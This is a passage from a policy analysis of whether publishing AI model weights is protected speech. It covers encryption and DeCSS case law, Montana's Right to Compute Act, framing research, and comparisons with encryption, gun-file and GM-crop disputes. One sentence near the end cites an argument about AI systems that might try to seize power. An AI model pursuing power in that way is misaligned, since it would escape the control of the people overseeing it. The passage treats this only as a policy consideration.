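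The licence was therefore a prior restraint, like the one that Defense Distributed later challenged over its gun files. Such a scheme may still survive if it limits officials' discretion. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court set three conditions. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case to suppress anything. Under the encryption rules, officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court.

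Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow, writing, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The ruling left open whether object code was protected. Snuffle was also an unusually good test case for Bernstein because its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything by itself, since he had left out an essential component. In dissent, Judge T.G. Nelson argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it, not talk about it.

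The opinion has no legal force. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government let Bernstein post his work before a larger group of judges could rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, credits the case with changing the export rules, though software companies were by then pressing hard for the same change.

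Peter Junger's case left a firmer precedent. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials said he could export a chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They said a court should consider what the code does when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it, and that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". They sent the case back to the lower court without applying that test, because the Commerce Department had just relaxed the encryption controls.

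### Corley's skeleton key

In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts film DVDs. Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, posted it on his website with an article about it. He said leaving the program out would have been like writing about a picture without printing it. Eight film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that forbids distributing tools for breaking copy protection. A judge ordered him not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that carried it.

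In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld both orders but accepted more of the speech claim than the Ninth Circuit had. It reasoned that a novel written entirely in object code would still be a novel, and that a program is speech even though it needs a computer, just as a recipe is speech even though it needs an oven. But the court gave programs less protection than recipes or blueprints, because a person has to understand a blueprint and act on it, while a program can do its work worldwide after the click of a mouse.

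The judges therefore separated the information in DeCSS from what the program did, and asked which the government was regulating. A rule is content-neutral if the government can justify it without referring to what anyone is saying, as it can with a limit on concert volume. The judges compared the ban on DeCSS to a ban on selling skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

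Content-neutral rules must pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not to burden much more speech than necessary. The ban on DeCSS passed because Corley had suggested no narrower way to prevent instant worldwide distribution. The judges upheld the ban knowing that hundreds of other sites had posted the program.

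A content-based rule, which depends on what someone says, must pass strict scrutiny, meaning that the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few rules survive this test. Corley lost because the court applied a test that was easier for the government to meet, so a developer who persuades a court that model weights are speech could lose in the same way.

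### Whether weights are speech

American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that it generally does not. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the source code for a toy model, he writes, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing by reading its weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, while a training process produces the weights and a machine uses them.

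He also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument against the Junger ruling. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because by the same reasoning everything would be speech about itself.

The unreadability argument is weaker than the padlock argument. The judges in Corley said that how easily a work can be understood is irrelevant to whether the Constitution protects it. But they did require that code convey information a human can understand, and it is hard to say what message a reader could recover from a trillion numbers.

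The opposing argument is that publishing weights is part of scientific discussion. The 2024 letter organised by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". In its own comment to the NTIA, CDT (2024) also advised that the First Amendment might limit the government's choices. The *Public Interest Comment* (2024) from the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, extended the argument to using open models as well as publishing them.

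Bernstein gives some support to the view that weights are speech, since Judge Fletcher valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the result. Researchers similarly use weights to check a developer's claims or study a model's internal workings. But a chemist's sample also lets colleagues check a claim, and a rule on shipping it is not normally censorship.

Whether the Constitution protects publishing model weights may depend on the release. The judges in Corley said that it never protects what a programmer tells the computer, does not necessarily protect what the programmer tells the user, and can protect what one programmer tells another. A university group that publishes a small model with a paper about its training is speaking largely to other researchers, as Bernstein was. A company that publishes a model for businesses to run is mostly supplying a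 working tool, as Corley was. The appeals court that ruled on Defense Distributed's files in February 2026 similarly asked who was communicating with whom and why.

Users might also have a claim. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what a model produces is speech, not conduct. If so, withholding weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Rozenshtein accepts that possibility and compares withholding weights to banning the sale of a video game, but replies that most people use AI through the cloud and don't need the weights. That reply is less convincing for a journalist who can't let a hosting company see a source's documents, though a court might answer that smaller models remain available.

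Recipients' rights matter most for Chinese models. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, would struggle to claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who want its weights could sue. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it.

### A licence to publish, test by test

A narrower rule than the MONITOR Act's might require developers to get a licence before publishing the weights of any model that scores above a set level on tests of how much it helps a novice make a biological weapon. If Congress passed such a rule, the government's burden in court would depend on how the court described the rule.

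| How the court sees it | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Publishing weights is not speech | A reasonable basis for the rule |
| It is speech, but the licence targets what the weights can do | A substantial interest, and no burden on much more speech than necessary |
| It is speech, and the licence targets what the model says | A compelling interest, and the least restrictive means |

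The licence would almost certainly survive if weights were not speech. If they were, the government would cite Corley and argue that it was regulating a dangerous capability, whatever ideas the weights conveyed. Preventing biological attacks is clearly an important enough aim, but it would be harder to meet the Sixth Circuit's requirement that the harms be real and that the rule relieve them "in a direct and material way". Officials would need evidence that the model gave people more help than they could already get, which is close to the NTIA's question about marginal risk. A developer could argue that the licence achieved nothing if people could download an equally capable Chinese model. A similar fact did not help Corley, although the government would have to explain why its rule was still worth having.

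The developer's best argument would be that the licence depended on content. The test would score the model's text, so a model would need permission to circulate only if its instructions were correct. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concede that a court might well see safety tests this way. But they think a licence could pass even strict scrutiny, and cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that those organisations were about to attack the United States.

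A developer would answer that the government had less restrictive choices, such as controlling the materials for biological weapons. Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, is more cautious about their analysis. Its page *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* presents a later version of the paper as a starting point.

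Congress could make the rule look more neutral by basing it on computing power, as California did in SB 53, because the number of training operations is unrelated to the content of a model's output. But such a threshold would also cover harmless models, so the licence would burden more publication than the danger justified. A capability threshold would target the danger more precisely but would be easier to challenge as regulation of content.

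The licence could also fail on procedural grounds. The Ninth Circuit relied on a Supreme Court ruling that even a neutral rule may not make speech depend on an official's unlimited discretion. A careful Congress would therefore publish the passing score, set a firm deadline, allow a quick court appeal and make the government prove that a refusal was justified. Mark and Scher note that courts do not always demand the full set of safeguards for neutral rules, such as those on park permits.

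Those safeguards would be awkward for regulators of weights. If officials missed the deadline and the law then allowed publication, nobody could undo the release. Regulators would therefore want a long deadline, but a longer deadline would make the scheme more like the one Bernstein defeated.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech and proposes that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections anyway. These protections would give the regime a better chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech, and would give developers a fairer process than the government owed them if courts decide otherwise. The proposal is a compromise that uses the liberty argument to limit how officials may restrict weights without forbidding them to do so.

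Courts would apply a much stricter test to a ban on publishing AI research. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, two justices whose votes helped decide the case would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative dangers from AI would justify a ban, since the 1979 case involved a weapon known to be destructive.

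### Montana's Right to Compute Act

State legislators can create a right without waiting for a court to decide what counts as speech. Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced Montana's bill on 24 January 2025, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press's *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) rests on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression, which legislators found to include a right to own and use "technological tools". If the state or a local government restricts the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources in a way that infringes those rights, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, a test close to strict scrutiny. The act defines computing resources to include hardware, software, algorithms,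 cryptography and machine learning, so it would almost certainly cover model weights on someone's own computer.

It is less clear that the act protects the person who publishes the weights. The right is to "own or make use of" computing resources, and the legislators defined a government action as one that restricts their use by the "owner or invitees". A developer could argue that publishing weights is a use of those resources, but a court might find that the strangers who download the file are not the developer's invitees.

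The act also lists examples of compelling interests, which makes it easier for the state to regulate in those areas:

- requiring risk policies for critical infrastructure that AI controls;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing nuisances from data centres.

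Copyright, patents and trade secrets are unaffected.

The act imposes one new duty. Anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control a critical infrastructure facility, such as a power plant, must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as the NIST framework. The policy can be written after the system goes into operation, and one prepared under federal rules is enough. A system is critical if it makes, or substantially influences, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. The act sets no penalty for failing to comply.

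Zolnikov's original bill was stricter. It required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed this requirement during amendment, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Open developers had little reason to fear the requirement because, unlike the shutdown duty in SB 1047, it would have applied to the operator, who can switch off a downloaded model as easily as any other.

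The preamble combines the liberty framing with national rivalry, citing the need to keep "a competitive edge over adversarial nations". But the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) puts the law in a chapter on agency actions affecting private property, which suggests that it most closely resembles limits on land and business regulation.

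### The bills that followed

Montana's act became the model for advocates in other states. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and companies that drafts model bills, promoted a New Hampshire bill by pointing to Montana's law. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, testified on a similar bill in Ohio and asked legislators to copy Montana's definition of a compelling interest. It told them that computational freedom "is not a privilege to be granted by the government".

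New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. Its bill, HB 1124, added privacy to property and free expression as grounds for the right, according to the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). A House committee backed it 15 to 0 and the House passed it on 11 March 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). In May the Senate sent it for further study, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that it did not become law.

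New Hampshire's House had already rejected a stronger version in January, a constitutional amendment providing that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed" (LegiList, *CACR 6*, 2026). The wording echoes the Second Amendment's on the right to bear arms. The amendment would have bound later legislatures. Within about two months, the House accepted the right as a statute, which a simple majority can repeal.

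Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*. *Right to compute explained*, from State Policy Network, a network of free-market think tanks, also lists a bill introduced in South Carolina.

Supporters focused more on state regulation of business than on open weights. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) gives moratoria on data centres as an example of what the right should restrain. NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) is a letter of support from a trade association of internet companies. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* says states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2025 and warns that many of them threaten free expression and property rights and help the Chinese Communist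 Party. The right would protect companies' data centres as well as dissidents' laptops.

### Whether a state right could stop Congress

A state right-to-compute law would not stop a federal limit on publishing weights, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Montana's legislators defined "government entity" to include only state and local bodies, and wrote that nothing in the act should be read as overriding federal law.

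Montana had taken a bolder approach with guns, declaring in 2009 that firearms made and kept within the state were exempt from federal regulation. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit ruled that federal law prevailed. The case for exempting model weights would be even weaker, since a file posted in Montana is immediately available in every other state.

States can refuse to help enforce federal law, because the Supreme Court does not let Congress force state officials to do so. Refusing would have little effect on a federal licence, because the licence would apply mainly to a few large developers and hosts, and federal officials could enforce it without help from Montana's police.

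Montana's Right to Compute Act could have more effect on the state's own rules. A resident could use it to challenge a city ordinance or an agency regulation that restricted running open-weight models. It would be a weaker obstacle to a state version of SB 1047, since the legislators who passed such a bill could amend the act in the same vote. If Congress required a licence to publish weights, a developer in Montana would have to make the same First Amendment argument as one in California.

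## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether framing predicted the outcome

A state right to compute cannot stop Congress from limiting open weights. Appeals to freedom can therefore protect open weights nationally only by persuading judges or the people who write federal rules. Political scientists who study how often arguments change what governments do find much larger effects in experiments than in legislatures.

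### Research on framing and policy

Researchers can easily produce framing effects in an experiment. Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Washington*, describe a classic experiment on lung cancer treatments. Researchers told one group how many of 100 patients would be alive after a year, 68 with surgery and 77 with radiation, and told another group how many would die, 32 and 23. The odds were identical, but many more people in the second group chose radiation.

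People usually hear competing framings of a political issue. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested how this affects opinion by having adults and students read arguments about urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Opposing arguments of similar strength tended to cancel out. A strong argument influenced opinion more than a weak one, even when people read the weak one more often. Anyone who follows the dispute over open weights hears about both freedom and security, so neither framing is likely to move opinion as far as it would alone.

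The largest American study looked at policy rather than opinion. Its best-known product is the book *Lobbying and Policy Change* by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), and the 2007 paper reports the team's findings on framing. The team picked lobbying organisations at random and asked each what it had most recently worked on, which produced a list of 98 issues. They interviewed 315 people, then returned to one person per issue 18 to 24 months later to ask whether the arguments had changed.

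Only four of the 98 issues had acquired a new framing, three of them only partly. The fourth was a tax on telephone bills, which phone companies wanted Congress to abolish. A weakening economy, rather than a better argument from a lobbyist, led legislators to see the tax as revenue they could not spare. Berry and colleagues explain the stability partly by opponents' resistance to any redefinition that hurts them. Lobbyists also lose credibility when they keep changing their case. Yet policy changed on 30 percent of the issues within two years and 40 percent within four, so something other than new framing, such as elections or outside events, was usually responsible.

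The study could not test the effect of an issue's first framing, because most of the issues were already well advanced. Two years was also too short to detect slow changes, such as the growing attention to wrongful convictions in the death penalty debate. Both limits matter for open weights, which American officials began to consider seriously only in 2023. Between 2024 and 2025 the federal government's main reason for supporting openness changed from research and competition to national leadership. Berry and colleagues would probably have counted that as at least a partial reframing. The change followed the arrival of a new president and the release of DeepSeek R1, which fits their view that events do more than lobbyists to reframe issues.

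European studies have found that framing matters more. Junk and Rasmussen (2018), in *Framing and lobbying success*, used newspaper coverage of 50 issues in five countries to trace the arguments of more than 600 businesses, unions and campaign groups. An organisation's own framing did not significantly affect whether it got what it wanted, but its side's collective framing did. The predicted chance of success was 26 percent when a side's framing was least consistent and 65 percent when it was most consistent.

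That finding is a correlation, and a side may agree on one argument because its members all want the same thing. The earlier disputes also fit the finding poorly. Opponents of encryption controls argued from both privacy and lost sales and won, while Defense Distributed and its allies consistently argued that code is speech and mostly lost.

Boräng and Naurin conducted 144 interviews with European Commission officials and lobbyists about 55 proposals from 2008 to 2010, to see whose framing the officials shared. They argue that heavy press coverage helps business groups because they dominate the coverage. Civil society groups gain when a proposal affects many interests, because narrow commercial arguments are then harder to promote. At one level of coverage, their model gave civil society groups a 46 percent chance of sharing the officials' framing and business groups a 13 percent chance.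 But a shared framing does not show who persuaded whom, and it is similarly unclear how much software groups influenced the AI Act's exemption for open models.

### How arguments move opinion on AI

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 experiment in which 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy were shown either a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation or no statement. Among those shown no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. An optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points and a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. A balanced statement raised it by 4.0, so the two sides did not fully cancel out.

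Little of this led to political action in the same experiment. Almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3 percent did. Hearing an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, who chose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. On average they preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. They also preferred international rules to national ones, which does not help the case for sovereignty.

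American polls find similar priorities. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, which found that voters preferred regulation even if America might lose its lead. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that between 59 and 78 percent supported oversight, depending on which of eight wordings was used. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. Still, although the wording changed support by up to 19 points, a majority supported oversight under all eight wordings.

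*Rally Around the Regulatory Polity*, by Heermann and Bien, is the closest test of the sovereignty framing. In December 2025 and January 2026 they ran experiments in Germany, France, Poland, Spain and Sweden, reminding some participants of Europe's dependence on China or the United States. They argue that worry about dependence raises support for sovereignty measures, while fear of economic retaliation can lower it.

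All these surveys concern AI or digital policy in general. A person who wants mandatory safety standards might still oppose a ban on downloading a Chinese model, so the surveys don't show that officials defied the public when they dropped the idea of such a ban in 2026.

### Twelve disputes compared

The four cases about open weights and the three older ones contain twelve separate disputes, because California and Washington made different decisions and four governments fought separately over encrypted data after 2013. The table gives the same five facts for each dispute.

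| Dispute | Main framings | Who stood to gain or lose | First rule proposed | Compromise offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047, 2024 | Security against innovation and open science | Developers faced liability and compliance costs | Safety and shutdown duties for the largest models | Shutdown only of copies the developer controls | Veto, then transparency rules in SB 53 |
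| US federal policy, 2023–25 | Security against research and competition, later national leadership | Meta and startups gained from openness | Licences for exporting closed weights only | Monitoring | No limit on open weights |
| EU AI Act, 2023–24 | Security against European competitiveness | Mistral and Aleph Alpha feared compliance costs | Duties on all foundation models | Voluntary codes, lighter duties for open models | Exemption that excludes the most powerful models |
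| China, 2026 | Sovereignty on both sides, and security | Laboratories gained users, the state gained influence | A bar on releasing top models, among other options | Three tiers of control | Draft with automatic licences for large open releases |
| Chinese models in the US, 2026 | Security and theft against competition and organisations' sovereignty | NVIDIA, hosts and startups against closed laboratories | Sanctions, blacklist or cloud ban | Safety tests for all capable models | No ban by early December |
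| US encryption exports, 1993–2000 | Liberty and commerce against security | Software firms lost sales, the NSA feared losing intercepts | Key escrow and short keys | 56-bit exports with key recovery | Most exports freed |
| Locked iPhone, US, 2016 | Liberty against security | Apple's reputation, the FBI's evidence | Order to write unlocking software | None adopted | Case withdrawn, no statute |
| Australia, 2018 | Liberty and trade against security | Technology firms feared losing foreign customers | Compulsory help with encrypted data | Ban on "systemic weakness" | Law passed with that limit |
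| Britain, 2025–26 | Liberty against security | Apple risked weakening a product worldwide | Order reportedly covering all users | Order reportedly limited to British users | Apple withdrew the feature in Britain |
| EU message scanning, 2022–26 | Liberty against child protection | Messaging services risked having to weaken their apps | Compulsory scanning, including encrypted messages | Voluntary scanning | Temporary permission that excludes encrypted messages |
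| Gun files, from 2013 | Liberty and gun identity against security | Small publishers, with no large industry behind them | Approval before posting | 2018 settlement allowing publication | Licence to post machine-ready files, state bans |
| GM crops, 1998–2015 | Sovereignty and identity against trade and science | Seed companies against organic growers | One approval for the whole EU | National opt-out | 19 states opted out |

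Security arguments appear in nearly every case, so they cannot explain why the results differ. Supporters of binding limits won in four disputes (Australia, Britain, gun files and GM crops) and lost in six, counting the unfinished European law on scanning as it now stands. The EU's AI Act and China's draft fall in between because they put conditions on only the most powerful open models.

### Four predictors

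Four factors might explain why governments left a technology alone: liberty arguments led the opposition, large firms opposed a limit, officials could not enforce a limit once copies existed, or a foreign rival offered the same thing. Each factor gives a simple prediction, that governments should leave the technology alone where the factor is present and limit it where the factor is absent. The next table scores these predictions on the ten disputes with a clear result.

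| Factor | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty arguments led the opposition | 4 | Australia, Britain, gun files, California, US federal policy, Chinese models in the US |
| Large firms opposed the limit | 6 | Australia, Britain, GM crops |
| Officials could not enforce a limit once copies existed | 7 | Gun files, locked iPhone, EU message scanning |
| A foreign rival was involved | 6 | California, locked iPhone, EU message scanning, GM crops |

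The row on firms covers nine disputes, because large companies were already scanning messages voluntarily in Europe and did not form a clear side.

Predicting "no limit" every time would have been right in six of the ten cases. Predictions based on liberty arguments do worse, those based on the presence of a foreign rival do no better, and those based on enforceability get one more case right. Ten cases are too few for this ranking to mean much, but the wrong predictions are informative.

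Of the ten disputes with a clear result, liberty arguments led in six and were absent or secondary in four. Governments adopted limits in three of the six and one of the four. The other three of those four all concerned open weights.

The sovereignty framing cannot predict whether a policy will favor openness or restriction. Chinese scholars used it both to defend open release and to justify export controls, and European governments used it to keep GM maize out of their countries' fields.

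The prediction based on firms is right in all six American disputes and wrong in all three foreign disputes it covers. Apple in Britain and Monsanto in the EU were foreign companies, so those governments had less reason to protect them. But Australia's own technology firms also lost. Mistral and Aleph Alpha lost in part, since they could not keep binding duties out of the AI Act even with three governments behind them. The prediction is also poor on timing, since American companies objected to encryption policy for nearly seven years before the government freed most exports.

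Enforceability predicted the outcomes best, though gun files are a serious exception because officials kept restricting them after copies had spread. In the two other cases where the prediction failed, a government could have forced Apple or a messaging service to comply and did not.

Enforceability explains where officials place a rule better than framing does. The EU and China put their conditions on developers before release, when there is still somebody to hold responsible. Washington did not restrict Chinese weights but tightened controls on chips, which inspectors can count. EU legislators kept the national opt-out for detectable GM crops and dropped it for gene-edited plants that laboratories may be unable to identify.

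Foreign competition affects policy differently depending on whether a country sells or buys a technology. When it sells, export controls cost it sales to foreign rivals, as American software firms argued in the 1990s. When it buys, a dominant foreign supplier gives it a reason to restrict imports or support its own producers. China does not fit the first pattern, because it successfully exports open models yet has proposed licences for them. The United States did not fit the second in 2026, because American startups wanted cheap Chinese models more than they wanted protection from them.

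The number of institutions that had to agree explains some of what the four factors leave unexplained, and it also helped to distinguish the disputes over encrypted data. Berry and colleagues likewise stress that American institutions place many obstacles in the way of any change, which helps defenders of existing policy. For open weights, existing policy in the United States was free publication.

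### Whether framing shapes the form of a rule

Framing might predict what form a compromise takes better than how strict it is. An official who accepts that code is speech will look for a way to exempt what people publish, while an official who thinks in terms of sovereignty will ask where a product comes from or where its users are. The table compares this expectation with nine rules and proposals.

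| Rule or proposal | Leading framing | Form | Fits the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption rule, 2000 | Liberty and commerce | Notice instead of a licence for published source code | Yes |
| EU permission for scanning, 2026 | Liberty | Encrypted messages excluded | Partly |
| Australian act, 2018 | Liberty | No weakness that endangers other users | No |
| British order as narrowed | Liberty, for Americans | British users only | No |
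| US gun-file rule, 2020 | Liberty and gun identity | Licence to post machine-ready files openly | No |
| GM opt-out, 2015 | Sovereignty | Bans by territory | Yes |
| Chinese draft, 2026 | Sovereignty and security | Controls at the border, with quick approval for open releases | Mostly |
| AI Act, 2024 | European competitiveness | Exemption for open models from anywhere, below a threshold | No |
| Evans's bill, 2026 | National identity | Support for models from a "U.S. person" | Yes |

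Appeals to sovereignty and national identity were more successful in these cases than appeals to liberty. The GM case is the strongest evidence, because governments asked for national choice, got a territorial opt-out, and restored it when the Commission tried to drop it for gene-edited plants. But "let each country decide" is both an argument about sovereignty and a description of the opt-out, so the framing was hardly distinct from the demand.

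The link between appeals to liberty and exemptions is weaker. The American rule of 2000 supports it, but legislators in Brussels and ministries in Beijing also treated published models more leniently, without a strong free-speech campaign pushing them to. Officials who think they cannot control published material have enough reason to exempt it.

Rules based on origin do not always come from sovereignty arguments either, since security arguments can also sort technology by nationality. Lawfare reports that seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the programme that removed Huawei equipment from American telephone networks. The annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Stout (2026) observes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the fight after Kimi K3 was more about who may build,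 copy and distribute AI than about what it can do.

Each side of the debate over banning Chinese models has picked a precedent that supports its own conclusion. Supporters of a ban cite Huawei, but that comparison has a weakness, since network equipment needs continuing support from its maker and downloaded weights do not. Opponents prefer to compare the models with electric cars. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that punitive tariffs on Chinese cars amount to a ban and have raised prices.

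The most common device in the open-weight cases, a threshold based on the computing power used in training, has little to do with freedom or sovereignty. California and the EU both set such thresholds, and China's draft uses the same measure as one of three tests. Özcan and colleagues want to replace thresholds with tiers of access based on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk", and explicitly reject ideology as a basis for deciding. Thresholds appeal to officials, whatever framing their government favours, because they are easy to state precisely and spare most developers.

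On balance, the evidence gives the narrower hypothesis some support for appeals to sovereignty and little for appeals to liberty. The strictness of the outcome seems unrelated to framing. Opponents used almost the same liberty arguments in Washington, Canberra and London, yet one government gained no new power while the other two could compel companies to help.

### Where encryption is a poor analogy

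Supporters of open weights often cite the encryption fight as a precedent. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already noted that AI and encryption both run on ordinary hardware, consist of immaterial algorithms, have many legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) draws the usual lesson, that export controls struggle against software people can copy at almost no cost. Dahlgren left open whether restricting open models was more like the old controls on public-key cryptography or like those on nuclear weapons.

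The comparison with encryption holds on one point, that copies are hard to control. This does not mean that freely releasing model weights will be as harmless as releasing encryption was. The two technologies differ in four ways that affect how harmful free release might be.

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while a capable model can help with both attack and defence. Encryption can hide a crime, but a stronger cipher does not help anyone break into a hospital's computers.

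Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need the same tools. Coin Center says the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 repeats the lesson of the first "Crypto War". Using an open model also let Hugging Face keep the stolen credentials on its own systems. The reply is reasonable for computer security, where a defender can patch a flaw as soon as a model finds it, but Amodei's point about slow vaccines makes it much weaker for biology.

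Encryption and open model weights differ in how much harm a single copy can do. A criminal with strong encryption can hide their own messages, but someone with one copy of a dangerous model could harm a great many people, and can strip out its safeguards and pass it on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a model whose expert knowledge of viruses could enable untrained people to make catastrophic biological weapons. It argues for testing each model and then weighing the harms and benefits of releasing it, with no prior commitment to openness.

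Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* offers a reply, though mainly about AI systems that might try to seize power. The best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, so if the closed models are safe, the world has six months' warning. The same reasoning applies to misuse by people only if developers of closed models look for the danger and report it, and if six months is long enough to act. That might be long enough for a software flaw but probably not for a new virus.

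Any laptop can encrypt a message, but running Kimi K3 takes an eight-chip server. That hardware requirement limits how many people can misuse the largest models privately, and it gives regulators something physical to control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that weights resemble encryption more than they resemble centrifuges, and concludes that governments should move their controls from the files to the chips. It suggests easing export restrictions for chipmakers that build in certified safety features.

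But an attacker does not need the server for a year. At November 2026 rental prices, a day costs about $1,300 and a week about $9,100, which many criminal groups could afford. A host might notice what they were doing, though people who worry about surveillance would object to hosts monitoring their customers. Chip controls would also do little about the fast improvement of small models, because people already own the laptops that run them.

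**Evidence of harm.** In the 1990s American officials warned that encryption would cripple wiretaps, but by 2010 it almost never had. With AI models, safety tests can measure some dangerous abilities before anyone is harmed. The case for concern rests on the Hugging Face break-in and the test results for Kimi K3, as well as on officials' predictions.

Supporters of open release can answer that an ability shown in a test is not yet a harm, that the break-in involved a closed model, and that the NTIA found in 2024 that existing models gave no more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did. But that finding is more than two years old and concerned much weaker models. The encryption precedent is also of limited reassurance, because the government could have recovered from a mistake. Police who lost a wiretap could often get the message from the suspect's computer, and a later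 Congress could have changed the law. If a government wrongly allowed the release of weights useful for making a biological weapon, it would have no similar workaround, and a later law could not undo the release.

### Few cases, and advocates who choose their arguments

Twelve disputes are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together, and the disputes are not fully independent. The AI Diffusion Rule followed the approach officials took to published source code in 2000, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation took part in both the encryption fight and the dispute over SB 1047. Several outcomes may still change because China has not finished its catalogue, European negotiators have not settled the law on scanning, and the Supreme Court could hear the gun-file case.

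The choice of cases introduces another bias. All the older disputes are well known because somebody argued loudly about freedom, sovereignty or identity. A fair test would include export rules that officials adopted or dropped without such an argument. Berry and colleagues sampled issues at random, and found that most attracted little publicity and many did not change at all. Famous disputes are more likely to have ended in a new rule, so the share of limits in the table doesn't show what usually happens to a proposal.

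Some of the scoring is also debatable. The prediction based on firms would have a better record if the AI Act counted as a win for its critics because no European model crossed its threshold in 2023. Australia's limit on systemic weakness might count as a success for the liberty argument, since it forbids the broadest kind of back door, although nobody outside government can tell how well it works.

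The hardest problem is that advocates choose their framing with the result in mind. *Framing in context*, a study of lobbying in the EU, starts from the observation that interest groups emphasise some parts of a proposal and ignore others to gain an advantage. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has taken over the discussion of open models and kept it shallow. If lobbyists are good at guessing what officials already believe, their framing will seem to work even when it changes nobody's mind.

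The bias can also make the liberty argument look weaker than it is, if the groups most likely to use it have few other resources and so often lose. Defense Distributed relied on free speech partly because it had no large industry to make the case about jobs and exports for it. The encryption campaigners had support from companies, so we can't tell from their victory what the liberty argument would have achieved alone.
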